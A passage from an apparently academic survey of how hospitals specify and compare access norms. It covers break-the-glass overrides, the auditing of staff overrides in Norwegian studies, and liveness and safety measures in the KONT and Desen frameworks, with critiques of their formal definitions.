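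The notation O(r | d) avoids these results because it makes the condition part of the obligation. Gasparini and colleagues use the obligations to compare possible outcomes. An outcome complies with O(r | d) if the physician has not disclosed anything or has filed a report. Suppose the hospital has the ban on disclosure, the reporting duty, and a rule against reporting disclosures that never happened, O(¬r | ¬d). Disclosing nothing and filing no report complies with all three. Disclosing the data and reporting the disclosure breaks only the ban. Disclosing the data without reporting it is worse because it also breaks the reporting duty.

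The reporting duty is no longer redundant, because without it the last two outcomes would rank equally. The norms also do not contradict each other, because the rule against false reports does not apply to a physician who has disclosed something. The three norms alone do not determine whether a false report is worse than a disclosure, so the hospital has to specify how severe each violation is.

### Breaking the glass

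Hospital record systems put overrides into practice through "break-the-glass" access, a name that recalls the pane over a fire alarm. Under role-based access control, a user's job determines which records the user may open. As Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009), in *How to securely break into RBAC*, explain, such a system can only grant or deny a request. Their model adds a third answer, which allows the user to break the glass. In the hospital it would work like this:

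1. A physician asks for an unconscious patient's record. The system finds no consent and denies the request, but offers an override.
2. The physician declares an emergency and enters a reason.
3. The system opens the record.
4. The system logs who opened the record, when, and for what stated reason.
5. Someone at the hospital later reads the entry and decides whether the reason justified the access.

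*A Generic Break-Glass Model* groups such steps into phases before, during and after the access. Brucker and Petritsch (2009) extended SecureUML, a visual language for specifying security rules in a system's design, so that designers can plan for overrides from the start. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* presents a design for a record card that patients carry. When a clinician scans the card, an option labelled "Break Glass" appears. The clinician must justify the override, which is logged automatically and reviewed later.

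The hospital thereby replaces a lock (regimentation) with a rule that physicians can break (regulation). Hystad (2014) notes that most safety-critical systems deny access when in doubt, whereas health care has to allow it.

 The remark comes from Hystad's *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records.

The wording of the hospital's underlying norm determines whether using the override breaches it, even if the software and the log are identical. Suppose the norm forbids physicians to open a record without consent *unless they declare an emergency*. A physician who invents an emergency then satisfies the exception and breaches nothing. If the ban is instead unconditional, every use of the override is a breach, and the physician has to show that the emergency was real.

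### When nobody knows whether there is an emergency

A system that offers overrides has to determine when to offer them. According to *Rumpole* (Marinovic, Dulay and Sloman, 2014), existing systems either list the situations that qualify or give selected users unlimited overrides. A list has the same weakness as any set of exceptions. Existing policy languages also default to "no emergency" when they have no evidence of one. This is a poor default in a disaster, when patients may arrive before anyone has entered anything into a computer.

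Rumpole is a policy language that represents gaps and contradictions in the evidence. Its rules use a logic with more than two truth values. In the simplest logic of this kind, a statement can be true, false, unknown (no evidence either way) or conflicting (evidence both ways). A hospital might use the four values as follows:

| Evidence | Status of *emergency* | Response to the physician |
|---|---|---|
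| Triage staff have recorded an emergency | true | open the record and require a short report |
| The patient is booked for a routine check-up | false | refuse the override |
| The system has no entry for the patient today | unknown | open the record and require a full report by the end of the shift |
| Triage staff have recorded an emergency, but the ward has recorded a discharge | conflicting | open the record once a second physician confirms |

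These responses are only illustrations, but they follow suggestions in Marinovic's earlier doctoral thesis, also titled *Rumpole*. The thesis proposes that where the evidence has gaps, a system could impose stricter obligations or involve more people in the override.

New evidence can change the response in either direction. If the triage staff record an emergency an hour later, the status changes from unknown to true, and the condition for the full report no longer holds. As in defeasible logic, a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. Marinovic, Dulay and Sloman built a logic programming language, Beagle, to define Rumpole.

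The thesis also deals with physicians who break the glass and then ignore the resulting obligations. A Rumpole policy can specify what happens when an obligation is violated. If the physician has filed no report by the end of the shift, for example, the policy could alert a supervisor, and if the report is still missing a day later, suspend the physician's right to further overrides. These steps form a chain of contrary-to-duty obligations that software monitors. Marinovic tested the approach by writing a policy for the override provisions of the HIPAA Privacy Rule.

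Rumpole cannot detect false declarations, though. A physician's own declaration is often the only evidence available, and staff who know that missing evidence counts in their favour have little reason to fill in the forms. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) instead evaluates override requests on verified evidence of an emergency and releases only the records relevant to that emergency, so a surgeon treating a head injury would presumably not see notes from a fertility clinic. Verification protects patients better against invented emergencies, but it requires time and working computers, which a hospital may lack in a disaster.

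### How often staff break the glass

The case for overrides assumes that staff use them rarely and that someone reviews each use. Studies from Norway cast doubt on both assumptions. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) analysed access logs from a hospital that relied heavily on overrides, which they call exception mechanisms. They found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was too large, and the reasons recorded in it too uninformative, to audit for misuse.

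*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review of ways to monitor staff behaviour, gives figures from an earlier study in Norway. In that study, 12,298 staff (about 45% of all users) opened about half of 100,000 patient records through self-authorisation, another name for breaking the glass. Overriding was therefore not confined to a few departments, and it is hard to believe that half of the patients were emergencies. The figures are shares of records and of staff, so they do not measure what proportion of all accesses were overrides.

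Hystad's thesis suggests that little had changed by 2014. It combines reports from a hospital trust's record database with a Delphi survey, in which a panel answers several rounds of questions and sees the group's earlier answers between rounds. One panel was made up of the record system's users and another of its administrators. Hystad concludes that staff needed to use overrides extensively to keep patients safe, and that nobody systematically followed up the long logs that resulted.

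If each of the roughly 50,000 records in the Norwegian figures produced a single log entry, and a reviewer needed five minutes to check each entry, the review would take more than 4,000 hours, or over two years of full-time work. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulates access at a fictional hospital and similarly concludes that a complete audit is unfeasible at a large hospital, and that checking even a few percent of the entries is a very large job.

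### Whether a frequent override is still an override

As far as the norms are concerned, an override used daily is still not an exception, though critics may object that it has become one. If staff override a ban a thousand times a day, they commit a thousand violations and owe the hospital a justification for each. Under an exception, the same actions would not be violations.

As a claim about accountability, however, the objection looks right for the hospitals in these studies. When physicians know that nobody reads the log, the override works much like an exception for anyone who types in a reason. The log also loses much of its value as a warning, because a curious employee's entry looks like thousands of legitimate ones.

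The cause seems to lie more in the ordinary rules than in the override. The simulation study mentions the time staff spend unblocking information they need for everyday work. The 2009 doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* draws on logs, workshops, observation and interviews, and concludes that designers should fit access rules to the way care actually proceeds. For instance, if a patient moves from surgery to intensive care, the intensive-care staff should get access without using the override.

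Norway has been moving towards such a system, called decision-based access, in which a decision about a patient's care opens the record to the staff involved. According to the simulation study, this should make auditing easier. But Hystad studied decision-based access in use and still found extensive overriding. The thesis does not measure whether overriding was more common under the old system, so the change may have reduced it.

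Better rules may not be enough if overriding has become a habit. Hospitals have a similar problem with automated medicine cabinets, which have an override that lets nurses take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of the research, reports that frequent non-urgent overrides worried many researchers. The suggested causes include queues at the cabinet, poor training, and confusion about which overrides the hospital allows. A hospital could reduce all of these without changing the override.

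Software could do some of the reviewing. The review of staff monitoring describes a method that compares each employee with colleagues who have similar security practices. This should work well if few people override the rules, but if 45% of users do, the comparison is likely to treat habitual overriding as normal and will mostly find people who are unusual in some other way.

These studies cover everyday care, not public emergencies, in which many physicians need overrides within a few hours. Suppose thirty unconscious patients arrive and five physicians open each record. The log would gain 150 entries that all give the same reason, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing from them. The hospital can foresee this case, so it would do better to write an exception that lets staff open the record of any unconscious emergency patient they are treating. The reviewer could then concentrate on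 the remaining entries, such as one for a physician who opened the record of a patient not in the hospital that night.

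## Measuring what a specification blocks and what it lets through

A hospital can settle conflicts between its rules with priorities, exceptions or overrides, but the resulting specification may still block something that staff are required to do, or permit something that should stay forbidden. Loosening the rules to fix the first problem can easily cause the second, so the hospital needs a way to measure both.

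### Two yes-or-no tests

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first failure. A care robot that finds a person on the floor must call emergency support within four minutes, but it must not call if the person does not assent. The exception is meant to respect the person's autonomy, but an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot never calls for the people who need help most. The paper proposes applying the ban only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot then needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

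Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, call rules that block desired behaviour *over-restrictive*, and rules that fail to prevent undesired behaviour *insufficient*. They define both in terms of traces, which are possible courses of events. If L(Rules) is the set of traces that obey every rule, and L(b) the set of traces in which behaviour b occurs, then:

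- the rules are over-restrictive for a desired behaviour b if L(Rules) ∩ L(b) = ∅, so b never occurs in a trace that obeys the rules;
- the rules are insufficient against an undesired behaviour b if L(Rules) ∩ L(b) ≠ ∅, so b occurs in at least one such trace.

A solver can check both conditions, even when no single rule is at fault. In one example, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. Its designers also want it to stay with the user for at least 30 minutes after a fall. Either rule alone would allow that, but together they make the robot leave within 25 minutes of the fall. Feng and colleagues applied their checks to 233 rules for nine systems and report 62 problems, a total that also includes conflicts and redundant rules. Co-authors who had not developed the method wrote the rules.

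The two tests set very different standards. A single permitted trace in which a patient gets surgery is enough to show that the rules are not over-restrictive for surgery, even if they block it for many other patients. A designer can ask about a narrower behaviour, such as surgery on an unconscious patient, but the answer is still yes or no, so a hospital comparing two imperfect rule books cannot tell from it which one blocks less.

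Both tests also cover only traces in which everyone obeys the rules. This is reasonable for a robot whose software enforces the rules, but physicians can disobey them.

### Liveness and safety when agents can disobey

Computer scientists have long divided requirements on programs into safety, which means that nothing bad happens, and liveness, which means that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction precise by treating an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. If an execution violates a safety property, there is a point after which no continuation can repair the violation. For a liveness property, every finite beginning α has a continuation β such that the whole execution αβ has the property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property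 and a liveness property.

"The physician never discloses the patient's data" is a safety property, because no later event can undo a disclosure. "The physician eventually operates" is a liveness property. Adding a deadline, as in "the physician operates within the hour", makes it a safety property, because nothing can repair the violation once the hour has passed. *KONT* leaves out time and treats operating as a liveness property.

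A programmer can sometimes prove that a program has such properties, but no one can prove that a physician will never gossip about patients. In *KONT*, Kafalı and colleagues therefore weaken both definitions. Liveness means that something good will eventually be done *unless someone is held to account*, and safety means that nothing bad happens *without someone being held to account*. An example of liveness is that physicians can always open patients' records, or the network administrators are held to account for the downtime. An example of safety is that patients' data stay private, or the hospital's administration is held to account for the disclosure.

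A set of norms can meet these definitions without helping the patient. If the surgeon never turns up and the hospital disciplines the surgeon, liveness holds even though the patient dies. The definitions rule out failures for which nobody is held accountable. Such a failure happens if a hospital's only norm on the matter is the authorisation to operate with consent. That authorisation does not bind the hospital when the patient is unconscious, so the specification is not live even in the weaker sense.

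### What a specification enables in each mode

To compare specifications, *KONT* first lists the requirements separately from the norms, as three sets of simple statements:

- **Control properties** constrain what agents may do. Examples are *authenticate* (the physician has logged in) and *consent*.
- **Desired properties** are things to achieve, such as *EHR* and *operate*.
- **Undesired properties** are things to avoid, such as *disclose*.

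An operating mode is a set of capabilities, each pairing an agent with a control property that the agent can bring about. The medical emergency mode lacks the patients' capability to consent, the server failure mode lacks the physicians' capability to log in, and the regular practice mode has both. A mode with neither capability would describe an emergency during a server failure, which Kafalı and colleagues do not test.

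A set of norms N *enables* a proposition r in mode M if it contains an authorisation a(X, Y, ant, con) such that r entails con, and at least one of these holds:

1. ant is "true", so the authorisation is unconditional;
2. X can bring about ant in M;
3. N itself enables ant in M.

Suppose that the hospital has two norms:

a(physician, hospital, consent, EHR)

a(patient, hospital, true, consent)

The physician may open the record once the patient consents, and the patient may consent at any time. In regular practice, the patient consents and the physician opens the record, so the hospital's norms enable *EHR*. In an emergency, no patient can consent, so according to Kafalı and colleagues the same norms do not enable it.

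The definition as printed does not give this result. The second authorisation is unconditional, so by condition 1 the norms enable *consent* in every mode, including the emergency. By condition 3 they then enable *EHR* in every mode. This happens because the definition requires the patient to have permission to consent, but not the ability. Condition 2 would not help, because it applies the capability test to the physician, who is authorised to open the record. To get the intended result, a modeller has to require that whoever must satisfy a control property is able to do so in that mode.

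The requirement that r entails con can also permit too much. It works for an authorisation to "open the record or operate", which should enable each of the two acts. But "open the record and disclose it" entails "open the record", so a permission to open records also enables doing both. Kafalı and colleagues add a lemma that norms which enable a proposition also enable whatever follows from it. With this lemma, any permission to open records would also permit disclosing them. The definition is safer when applied only to single acts, without the lemma.

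### Three ways to compare specifications

The simplest comparison is flexibility. One set of norms is as flexible as another in a given mode if it enables everything that the other enables there. Kafalı and colleagues compare two sets of norms in regular practice. The first lets physicians open records unconditionally and has no norm about operations. The second lets them open records after logging in and operate once the patient consents. Extending the comparison to the other two modes gives this:

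| Mode | First set enables | Second set enables | More flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practice | EHR | EHR, operate | second |
| Medical emergency | EHR | EHR | equally flexible |
| Server failure | EHR | operate | neither |

In a server failure, each set enables something the other does not, so they cannot be ranked. *KONT* calls one set as flexible as another overall only if it is as flexible in every mode, and many pairs will not meet that condition.

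Liveness concerns what agents are committed to do. Set A is as live as set B if, whenever B contains a commitment to a desired property and the commitment's antecedent is enabled, A contains that commitment and enables its antecedent too. A physician committed to prescribing drugs and treating the patient in all cases owes everything that a physician committed to prescribing after logging in owes, and more, so the first commitment makes a specification more live.

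The relation holds whether or not anyone can fulfil the commitment. A hospital could make its specification more live by committing surgeons to operate in a theatre that stays locked. This fits the weakened definition of liveness, since there would be someone to hold to account, but it would do little to help the patients.

Safety works the same way, with prohibitions in place of commitments and undesired properties in place of desired ones. In Kafalı and colleagues' example, one hospital forbids physicians to disclose patient data, and another forbids them to disclose the data or to consult colleagues. They call the second hospital safer. Taken literally, however, their definition makes the two equally safe, because it counts only prohibitions whose consequent entails an undesired property. Both hospitals forbid disclosure itself, and forbidding "consult or disclose" adds no safety because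 "consult or disclose" does not entail "disclose". This result seems better than theirs if the hospital wants to avoid only disclosure, especially in an emergency, when physicians need to consult each other.

Some prohibitions do not increase safety under the definition. The hospital wants to prevent operations without consent, but the lists of requirements contain only simple statements, and *operate* is on the desired list. A ban on operating without consent therefore makes the hospital no safer by this measure. For the ban to count, a modeller would have to add a separate undesired statement, such as *unconsented_operation*.

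### Loss, gain, boost and trade-off

Kafalı and colleagues picture each specification as a point on a graph with liveness on one axis and safety on the other. A curve marks the optimal specifications, those that cannot improve on one axis without getting worse on the other. They start below the curve, with a hospital that authorises logged-in experts to operate:

a(physician, hospital, authenticate ∧ expert, operate)

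| Move | Change to the norms | Liveness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | also authorise physicians to disclose patient data | same | lower |
| Gain | accept a state-wide login instead of the hospital's own | higher | same |
| Boost | verify physicians through a central registry, and forbid them to open records without registered credentials | higher | higher |
| Trade-off | having made the boost, also accept physicians from international hospitals | higher | lower |

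The first three moves start from the original hospital. The boost reaches the curve, and the trade-off then moves along it. A hospital below the curve should look for a gain or a boost before it gives anything up. The example shows why one may exist, since the hospital's own login was a poor substitute for checking whether a physician is competent and can be identified.

The graph is only schematic, and the formal relations do not reproduce it. None of the four moves changes a commitment, so the "as live as" relation does not distinguish them. The gains in liveness are actually gains in flexibility. The boost is supposed to improve safety by restricting access to records, but elsewhere in *KONT* access to records is a desired property, and prohibiting a desired property does not count towards safety.

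A hospital also need not occupy the same point in every situation. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) describes a system with two liveness objectives, which together guarantee that no agent starves forever. The paper proves that no fixed set of norms achieves both objectives, whereas norms that change with circumstances can. Its norms are constraints that agents cannot break, so the result applies most directly to technical controls such as the hospital's record system.

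### The surgery experiment

Kafalı and colleagues also put numbers on liveness and safety. They compared a strict and a relaxed specification for the hospital in ECLiPSe, a programming system in which one states constraints and a solver lists every solution that satisfies them. Multiagent Systems and Service-Oriented Computing Laboratory's *Kontes*, a page about the code, gives the conditions under which a physician may perform a procedure:

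| Condition | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Login | at Hospital A | at any hospital |
| Expertise | is an expert in the procedure | also formally vouches for being one |
| Patient's consent | required | not required |

The relaxed conditions apply only outside regular practice. The scores are:

liveness = supported procedures ÷ all procedures

safety = 1 − (procedures by outside physicians ÷ supported procedures)

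"All procedures" means the 48 that would be possible under a perfectly live specification, which places no constraints on surgery. A perfectly safe specification lets no outside physician operate.

| Mode | Strict: supported | Strict: liveness | Strict: safety | Relaxed: supported | Relaxed: liveness | Relaxed: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practice | 9 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 9 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
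| Medical emergency | 5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 35 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Server failure | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

The emergency scores for liveness are 5 ÷ 48 = 0.104 and 35 ÷ 48 = 0.729. The paper does not give the number of procedures by outside physicians, but it must be 30 of the 35, because only 30 gives a safety score of 0.14 (1 − 30 ÷ 35 = 0.143). The hospital's own staff performed the other five, as many as under the strict specification. The outside physicians therefore account for all of the improvement in liveness and all of the fall in safety.

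In the emergency, the hospital has to choose between supporting seven times as many procedures and barring outsiders from its operating theatres. This is a trade-off, but Kafalı and colleagues label the relaxed specification "Enhanced", the term their graph uses for the result of a gain. A gain is supposed to leave safety unchanged.

The simulated emergency also differs from the one in the theory. The strict specification requires consent, so it should support no procedures if no patient could consent. It supports five, so presumably some patients in the simulation have consented.

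### What the scores leave out

In a server failure, the strict specification supports no procedures, so the formula for its safety score gives 1 − 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The paper reports a perfect 1.00, apparently because a hospital that does nothing can't do anything bad. The traditional definition of safety also counts inaction as safe, since a program that never acts discloses nothing. So a hospital that ranked its options by safety alone would choose to send every patient away.

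Using all 48 procedures as the denominator for safety too would avoid the division by zero. The strict specification would then score 1.00 in every mode, and the relaxed one would score 1 − 30 ÷ 48 = 0.38 in an emergency and 1 − 10 ÷ 48 = 0.79 in a server failure. This reverses the result of the original formula, which rates the relaxed specification as less safe in the server failure than in the emergency. Neither formula is obviously right. The original measures how likely a given operation is to involve an outsider, while the alternative measures how much outsiders do in total. A hospital that worries about the number of outsiders reading its records would probably want the alternative.

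Counting every procedure by an outside physician as unsafe is a cruder simplification. An outsider who saves a patient without disclosing any of the patient's data lowers the safety score, while a staff surgeon who sells that data does not affect it. During the server failure, the hospital's own surgeons may not operate because they cannot log in, but outsiders who have logged in elsewhere may. Letting staff surgeons identify themselves with their name badges instead would raise both scores. The scores also don't measure accountability, which is the reason for the new definitions of liveness and safety, so an outsider who has promised to answer to the hospital for any disclosure counts the same as one who has made no promise.

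A measure based on actual harm would be more informative. *How Good Is a Security Policy against Real Breaches?*, a case study of HIPAA, compares each clause of a policy with descriptions of reported breaches to find those the policy fails to cover. This would distinguish a hospital that forbids outside physicians to disclose data from one that gives them access without forbidding disclosure. It would not measure liveness, though, and it depends on breaches having been noticed and reported.

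A specification would get a perfect liveness score of 1.00 if it let anyone, expert or not, perform any operation, so a hospital should not aim for one. The 48 "procedures" also seem to be alternative ways of allocating operations rather than individual operations. According to the Multiagent Systems and Service-Oriented Computing Laboratory, the solver finds all possible ways of allocating procedures within a cost limit, and Kafalı and colleagues call the supported procedures "alternatives". If the 48 are allocations, a score of 0.73 does not mean that the hospital can treat 73% of its patients. Suppose four patients need one operation and four need another, and each allocation includes at least one of every operation the rules allow. There are sixteen allocations, because each operation can be performed one to four times. If the rules block the second operation, four allocations remain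 and the score is 0.25, although half the patients can still have surgery.

Kafalı and colleagues call their metrics heuristic and present them as one choice among several. They say the results corroborate their theory, but the support is weak because both results follow almost directly from the set-up. Relaxing the conditions can only add procedures, so if outsiders perform the added procedures and outsiders count as unsafe, safety has to fall. The formal relations of liveness and safety compare commitments to operate and prohibitions on disclosure, but the scores involve neither.

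Finally, the scores depend on *KONT*'s assumption that norms do not conflict. Suppose the hospital adopts the relaxed specification for emergencies but forgets to withdraw its old ban on operating without consent. The solver would still find 35 supported procedures and a liveness of 0.73, because the calculation doesn't include prohibitions on operating. But a surgeon who has read the ban might refuse to operate on any unconscious patient.

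## Rewriting norms to meet requirements

*Desen*, by Kafalı and colleagues, proposes a procedure for deciding which rule to change, and how, when a hospital's rules block too much. A program checks the hospital's specification against a list of requirements. If the specification fails to meet one, the designer rewrites a norm or a technical control according to a standard pattern, and the program checks the result.

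### What makes a specification correct

In 1997, Zave and Jackson described the software engineer's task with a formula:

A, M ⊢ R

The assumptions (A) and the technical controls, or mechanisms (M), must together entail the requirements (R). In a hospital, much also depends on what people do, so Kafalı and colleagues add the norms (N):

A, M, N ⊢ R

The requirements must hold if the assumptions are true, the software works and everyone complies with the norms.

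An assumption has the form ⟨h, b⟩, which means h is true whenever b is. The hospital's specification includes ⟨¬consent, emergency⟩, so no patient can consent in an emergency. It also includes the assumptions that physicians are trustworthy and that trustworthy agents comply with the norms in force.

A mechanism has the form m(enabler, add, delete). When the enabler is true, the mechanism can make the statements in the add list true and those in the delete list false. For example, m(password, {logged_in}, {}) logs in a physician who supplies the password, and m(logged_in, {}, {logged_in}) lets the physician log out.

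Kafalı and colleagues run the check with NuSMV, a model checker (a program that explores all the states a system can reach). The states form a tree that branches wherever different things could happen next, so each path is one possible course of events. The researchers discard the paths on which somebody violates a norm and test the requirements on the rest. A prohibited act is therefore impossible in the test, although a real physician could still do it.

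*Desen* also requires at least one state that satisfies all the norms. This tests the whole set for conflicts at once, so it could detect the conflict among the three instructions about informing a patient's mother, which pairwise methods miss.

However, the printed translation into NuSMV leaves out each norm's antecedent. An authorisation counts as satisfied once somebody uses it, and a prohibition only if the forbidden act never happens. Suppose the hospital authorises physicians to inform families in an emergency and forbids them to do so at other times. These norms are never in force together, but under this translation no state satisfies both, because physicians would have to inform a family to satisfy the authorisation and never inform one to satisfy the prohibition.

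It would be better to count a path as compliant if nobody on it violates a norm that is in force. Kafalı and colleagues seem to intend this, since they describe the discarded paths as those with violations. Their repair of the hospital's norms also depends on it, because otherwise a ban on informing families outside emergencies would rule out informing them during an emergency too.

### Requirements about possible courses of events

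Kafalı and colleagues write the requirements in computation tree logic, the branching-time logic they also use for events that never happen. Three of its operators are enough here:

- **AG p:** on every path, p is true at every moment.
- **AF p:** on every path, p is true at some moment.
- **EF p:** on at least one path, p is true at some moment.

The hospital has three requirements, the last of which takes two formulas:

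| Requirement | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| R-Disclose | Nobody shares a patient's data with third parties without the patient's consent | AG ¬(¬consent ∧ share_PHI_thirdparty) |
| R-Share | In a national emergency, physicians may share a patient's data with the family without consent | EF (emergency ∧ ¬consent ∧ share_PHI_family) |
| R-Communication | Patients may request confidential communications in ordinary practice | EF (¬emergency ∧ confidential_communication) |
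| | There are no confidential communications in an emergency | AG (emergency → AF ¬confidential_communication) |

R-Share requires a permission, so its formula is satisfied if somebody informs the family on at least one path, even if nobody does on the others. This standard is as low as that of the test for over-restrictive rules.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2016), in *Revani*, has a version that covers every disaster:

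AG (disaster → EF PHI_shared)

From any moment at which there is a disaster, some path must lead to the sharing of data. But this formula does not mention consent, and the sharing may happen after the disaster is over. Combining the two versions comes closer to what the hospital wants:

AG (emergency → EF (emergency ∧ ¬consent ∧ share_PHI_family))

The second formula for R-Communication is weaker than its description. It requires only that there be no confidential communication at some moment, which could be long after the emergency has ended. A direct translation of the description would be AG (emergency → ¬confidential_communication).

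But that would go further than the HIPAA waiver, which does not stop patients from making requests. The hospital's initial specification already reflects this by committing physicians to accommodate such requests only outside an emergency.

### Comparing the strength of norms

To repair a specification in small steps, a designer has to know whether a change makes a norm stronger or weaker. In *Desen*, a norm of any type becomes stronger if it applies in more circumstances. A commitment also becomes stronger if its consequent demands more, whereas a prohibition or an authorisation becomes stronger if its consequent covers more acts.

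| Type | Stronger norm | Weaker norm |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | c(physician, hospital, true, operation ∧ clinic) | c(physician, hospital, emergency, operation) |
| Prohibition | p(physician, hospital, true, share_PHI_family ∨ share_PHI_thirdparty) | p(physician, hospital, emergency, share_PHI_thirdparty) |
| Authorisation | a(physician, hospital, true, own_patients ∨ other_patients) | a(physician, hospital, true, own_patients) |

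Suppose two norms of the same type hold between the same parties. The first has antecedent r and consequent u, and the second has antecedent s and consequent v. For commitments, the first norm is at least as strong as the second if s ⊢ r and u ⊢ v. For prohibitions and authorisations, it is at least as strong if s ⊢ r and v ⊢ u.

Kafalı and colleagues call an authorisation stronger when it gives physicians more freedom, so "stronger" does not mean safer here. Someone responsible for security might well use the word for the stricter authorisation.

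They add that whoever satisfies the stronger norm also satisfies the weaker one. This is clearly true of commitments and prohibitions. It is true of authorisations if the hospital satisfies them by not blocking any act they cover. It is false of authorisations under the NuSMV translation, where using an authorisation counts as satisfying it. A physician who opens only the record of another physician's patient then satisfies the stronger authorisation in the table but not the weaker one.

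Many norms cannot be ranked by strength. For example, one norm might ban giving data to third parties at any time, while another bans giving data to anyone when there is no emergency. Neither is stronger, because the first applies in more circumstances and the second covers more acts.

### Patterns for changing norms and software

Each of *Desen*'s patterns is a template for one kind of change. The examples in the table come from Kafalı and colleagues, except those for Denial and Overseer.

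| Group | Pattern | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | Liability | strengthen a commitment | physicians must do clinic duty as well as operate |
| | Grant | strengthen an authorisation | physicians may open other physicians' patients' records too |
| | Denial | strengthen a prohibition | a ban on telling third parties now covers families |
| Weakening | Release of Liability | weaken a commitment | physicians must operate but no longer do clinic duty |
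| | Revoke | weaken an authorisation | patients may request confidentiality only outside emergencies |
| | Accessibility | weaken a prohibition | physicians may tell families in an emergency |
| Amendment | Responsibility | strengthen an authorisation and add a commitment | physicians may open records on their phones but must lock them |
| | Limitation | weaken a prohibition and add another | physicians may share data with colleagues, who must not publish it |
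| Overseer | Overseer | commit a second party to see that a norm is kept | a staff physician must make sure an outside physician discloses nothing |
| Technical | Enabler | relax the condition for a mechanism | records open with consent *or in an emergency* |
| | Blocker | tighten the condition for a mechanism | a confidentiality request overrides consent only outside emergencies |
| Sociotechnical | Normify | relax a mechanism and add a commitment | computers log users out after two hours instead of 15 minutes, and physicians must log out before leaving |
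| | Mechanize | replace a norm with a mechanism and forbid tampering | a plugin clears a public computer's cache, and physicians must not remove it |

There is also a pattern called Spawn, which creates a new norm or mechanism where changing an existing one would not help.

The sociotechnical patterns move a rule between people and software. Normify turns a software control into a norm that people are expected to follow. It suits controls that are too strict for daily work, which staff often get around by sharing passwords or writing them down. Mechanize moves a rule from people to software and suits tasks that people forget. Kafalı and colleagues cite a 2010 breach that disclosed more than 300,000 patient records because no one had erased a photocopier's memory.

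A designer may apply a weakening pattern only to a norm in a set called max(C), max(A) or max(P), depending on the norm's type. These sets presumably contain the strongest norms of each type, because weakening a norm has no effect while a stronger one covers the same cases. If the hospital forbids physicians to share data with anyone and separately forbids them to share it with families, relaxing the second ban changes nothing.

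The condition does not prevent every such mistake. Two bans can cover the same act without either being stronger, and relaxing one then leaves the other in force. A designer who relaxes a hospital's emergency rules can therefore still overlook an old ban, and has to rerun the model checker to find out.

The template for Limitation also needs a correction. As printed, it makes the new prohibition apply once somebody does what the relaxed prohibition still forbids. In the example with colleagues, the colleague would be forbidden to publish the data only after somebody had published it. The prohibition should presumably take effect when the physician shares the data with the colleague.

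### Solution 1: new norms

The hospital starts with a blanket ban on sharing data without consent:

p(physician, hospital, ¬consent, share_PHI_thirdparty ∨ share_PHI_outside_physician ∨ share_PHI_family)

The ban meets R-Disclose but blocks R-Share. Patients cannot consent in an emergency, so a physician cannot inform a family during one and still comply. R-Communication also fails, because patients are authorised to request confidential communications at all times.

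Kafalı and colleagues describe one repair that changes only norms:

1. **Accessibility.** Replace the blanket ban with three weaker ones, two of which exempt emergencies:

   p(physician, hospital, ¬consent, share_PHI_thirdparty)

   p(physician, hospital, ¬consent ∧ ¬emergency, share_PHI_outside_physician)

   p(physician, hospital, ¬consent ∧ ¬emergency, share_PHI_family)

2. **Limitation.** Forbid outside physicians to pass data on:

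   p(outside_physician, hospital, true, share_PHI_thirdparty)

3. **Revoke.** Authorise patients to request confidential communications only outside an emergency:

   a(patient, hospital, ¬emergency, confidential_communication)

The results, as Kafalı and colleagues report them, show why one step is not enough:

| | R-Disclose | R-Share | R-Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | met | not met | not met |
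| After Accessibility | not met | met | not met |
| After Limitation | met | met | not met |
| After Revoke | met | met | met |

Accessibility breaks R-Disclose because the staff may now share data with outside physicians, and no norm yet forbids those physicians from disclosing it. A designer who checked only the requirement under repair would miss this.

The new norms also remove the apparent conflict over the outside physician who informs a patient's mother. The formal specification treats sharing with families and sharing with third parties as separate acts, so the ban on outside physicians does not cover telling the mother.

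However, nobody is authorised to inform her. R-Share holds only because no norm forbids the sharing, so physicians have a weak permission. If a locked computer keeps a physician from finding the family's telephone number, the hospital has broken no norm. A hospital that wants to be accountable for such obstacles should use Spawn to add an authorisation, such as a(physician, hospital, emergency, share_PHI_family).

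The emergency exemption also covers patients who are awake and refuse, because the specification does not distinguish refusal from incapacity.

The last step is the least convincing. Withdrawing the patient's authorisation neither forbids a request nor makes one impossible, so it repairs R-Communication only if patients can do nothing without authorisation. The specification does not treat other acts that way. Physicians, for instance, may inform families without authorisation.

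### Solution 2: new software

The other repair relies mainly on software, which Kafalı and colleagues expect to cost more but to carry less risk:

1. **Mechanize.** Remove the blanket ban and add a mechanism that prevents sharing without consent:

   m(¬consent, {}, {share_PHI_thirdparty, share_PHI_outside_physician, share_PHI_family})

2. **Limitation.** Forbid outside physicians to pass data to third parties, in case the software fails.
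3. **Blocker.** Let a request for confidential communications override the patient's consent only outside an emergency.

This repair does not meet R-Share under the printed definitions. The mechanism prevents sharing whenever consent is absent, even in an emergency. The specification assumes that consent is always absent in an emergency, so the software stops physicians from informing families in the situation R-Share is meant to cover. Because the software now enforces the blanket ban, physicians can no longer break it even with good reason.

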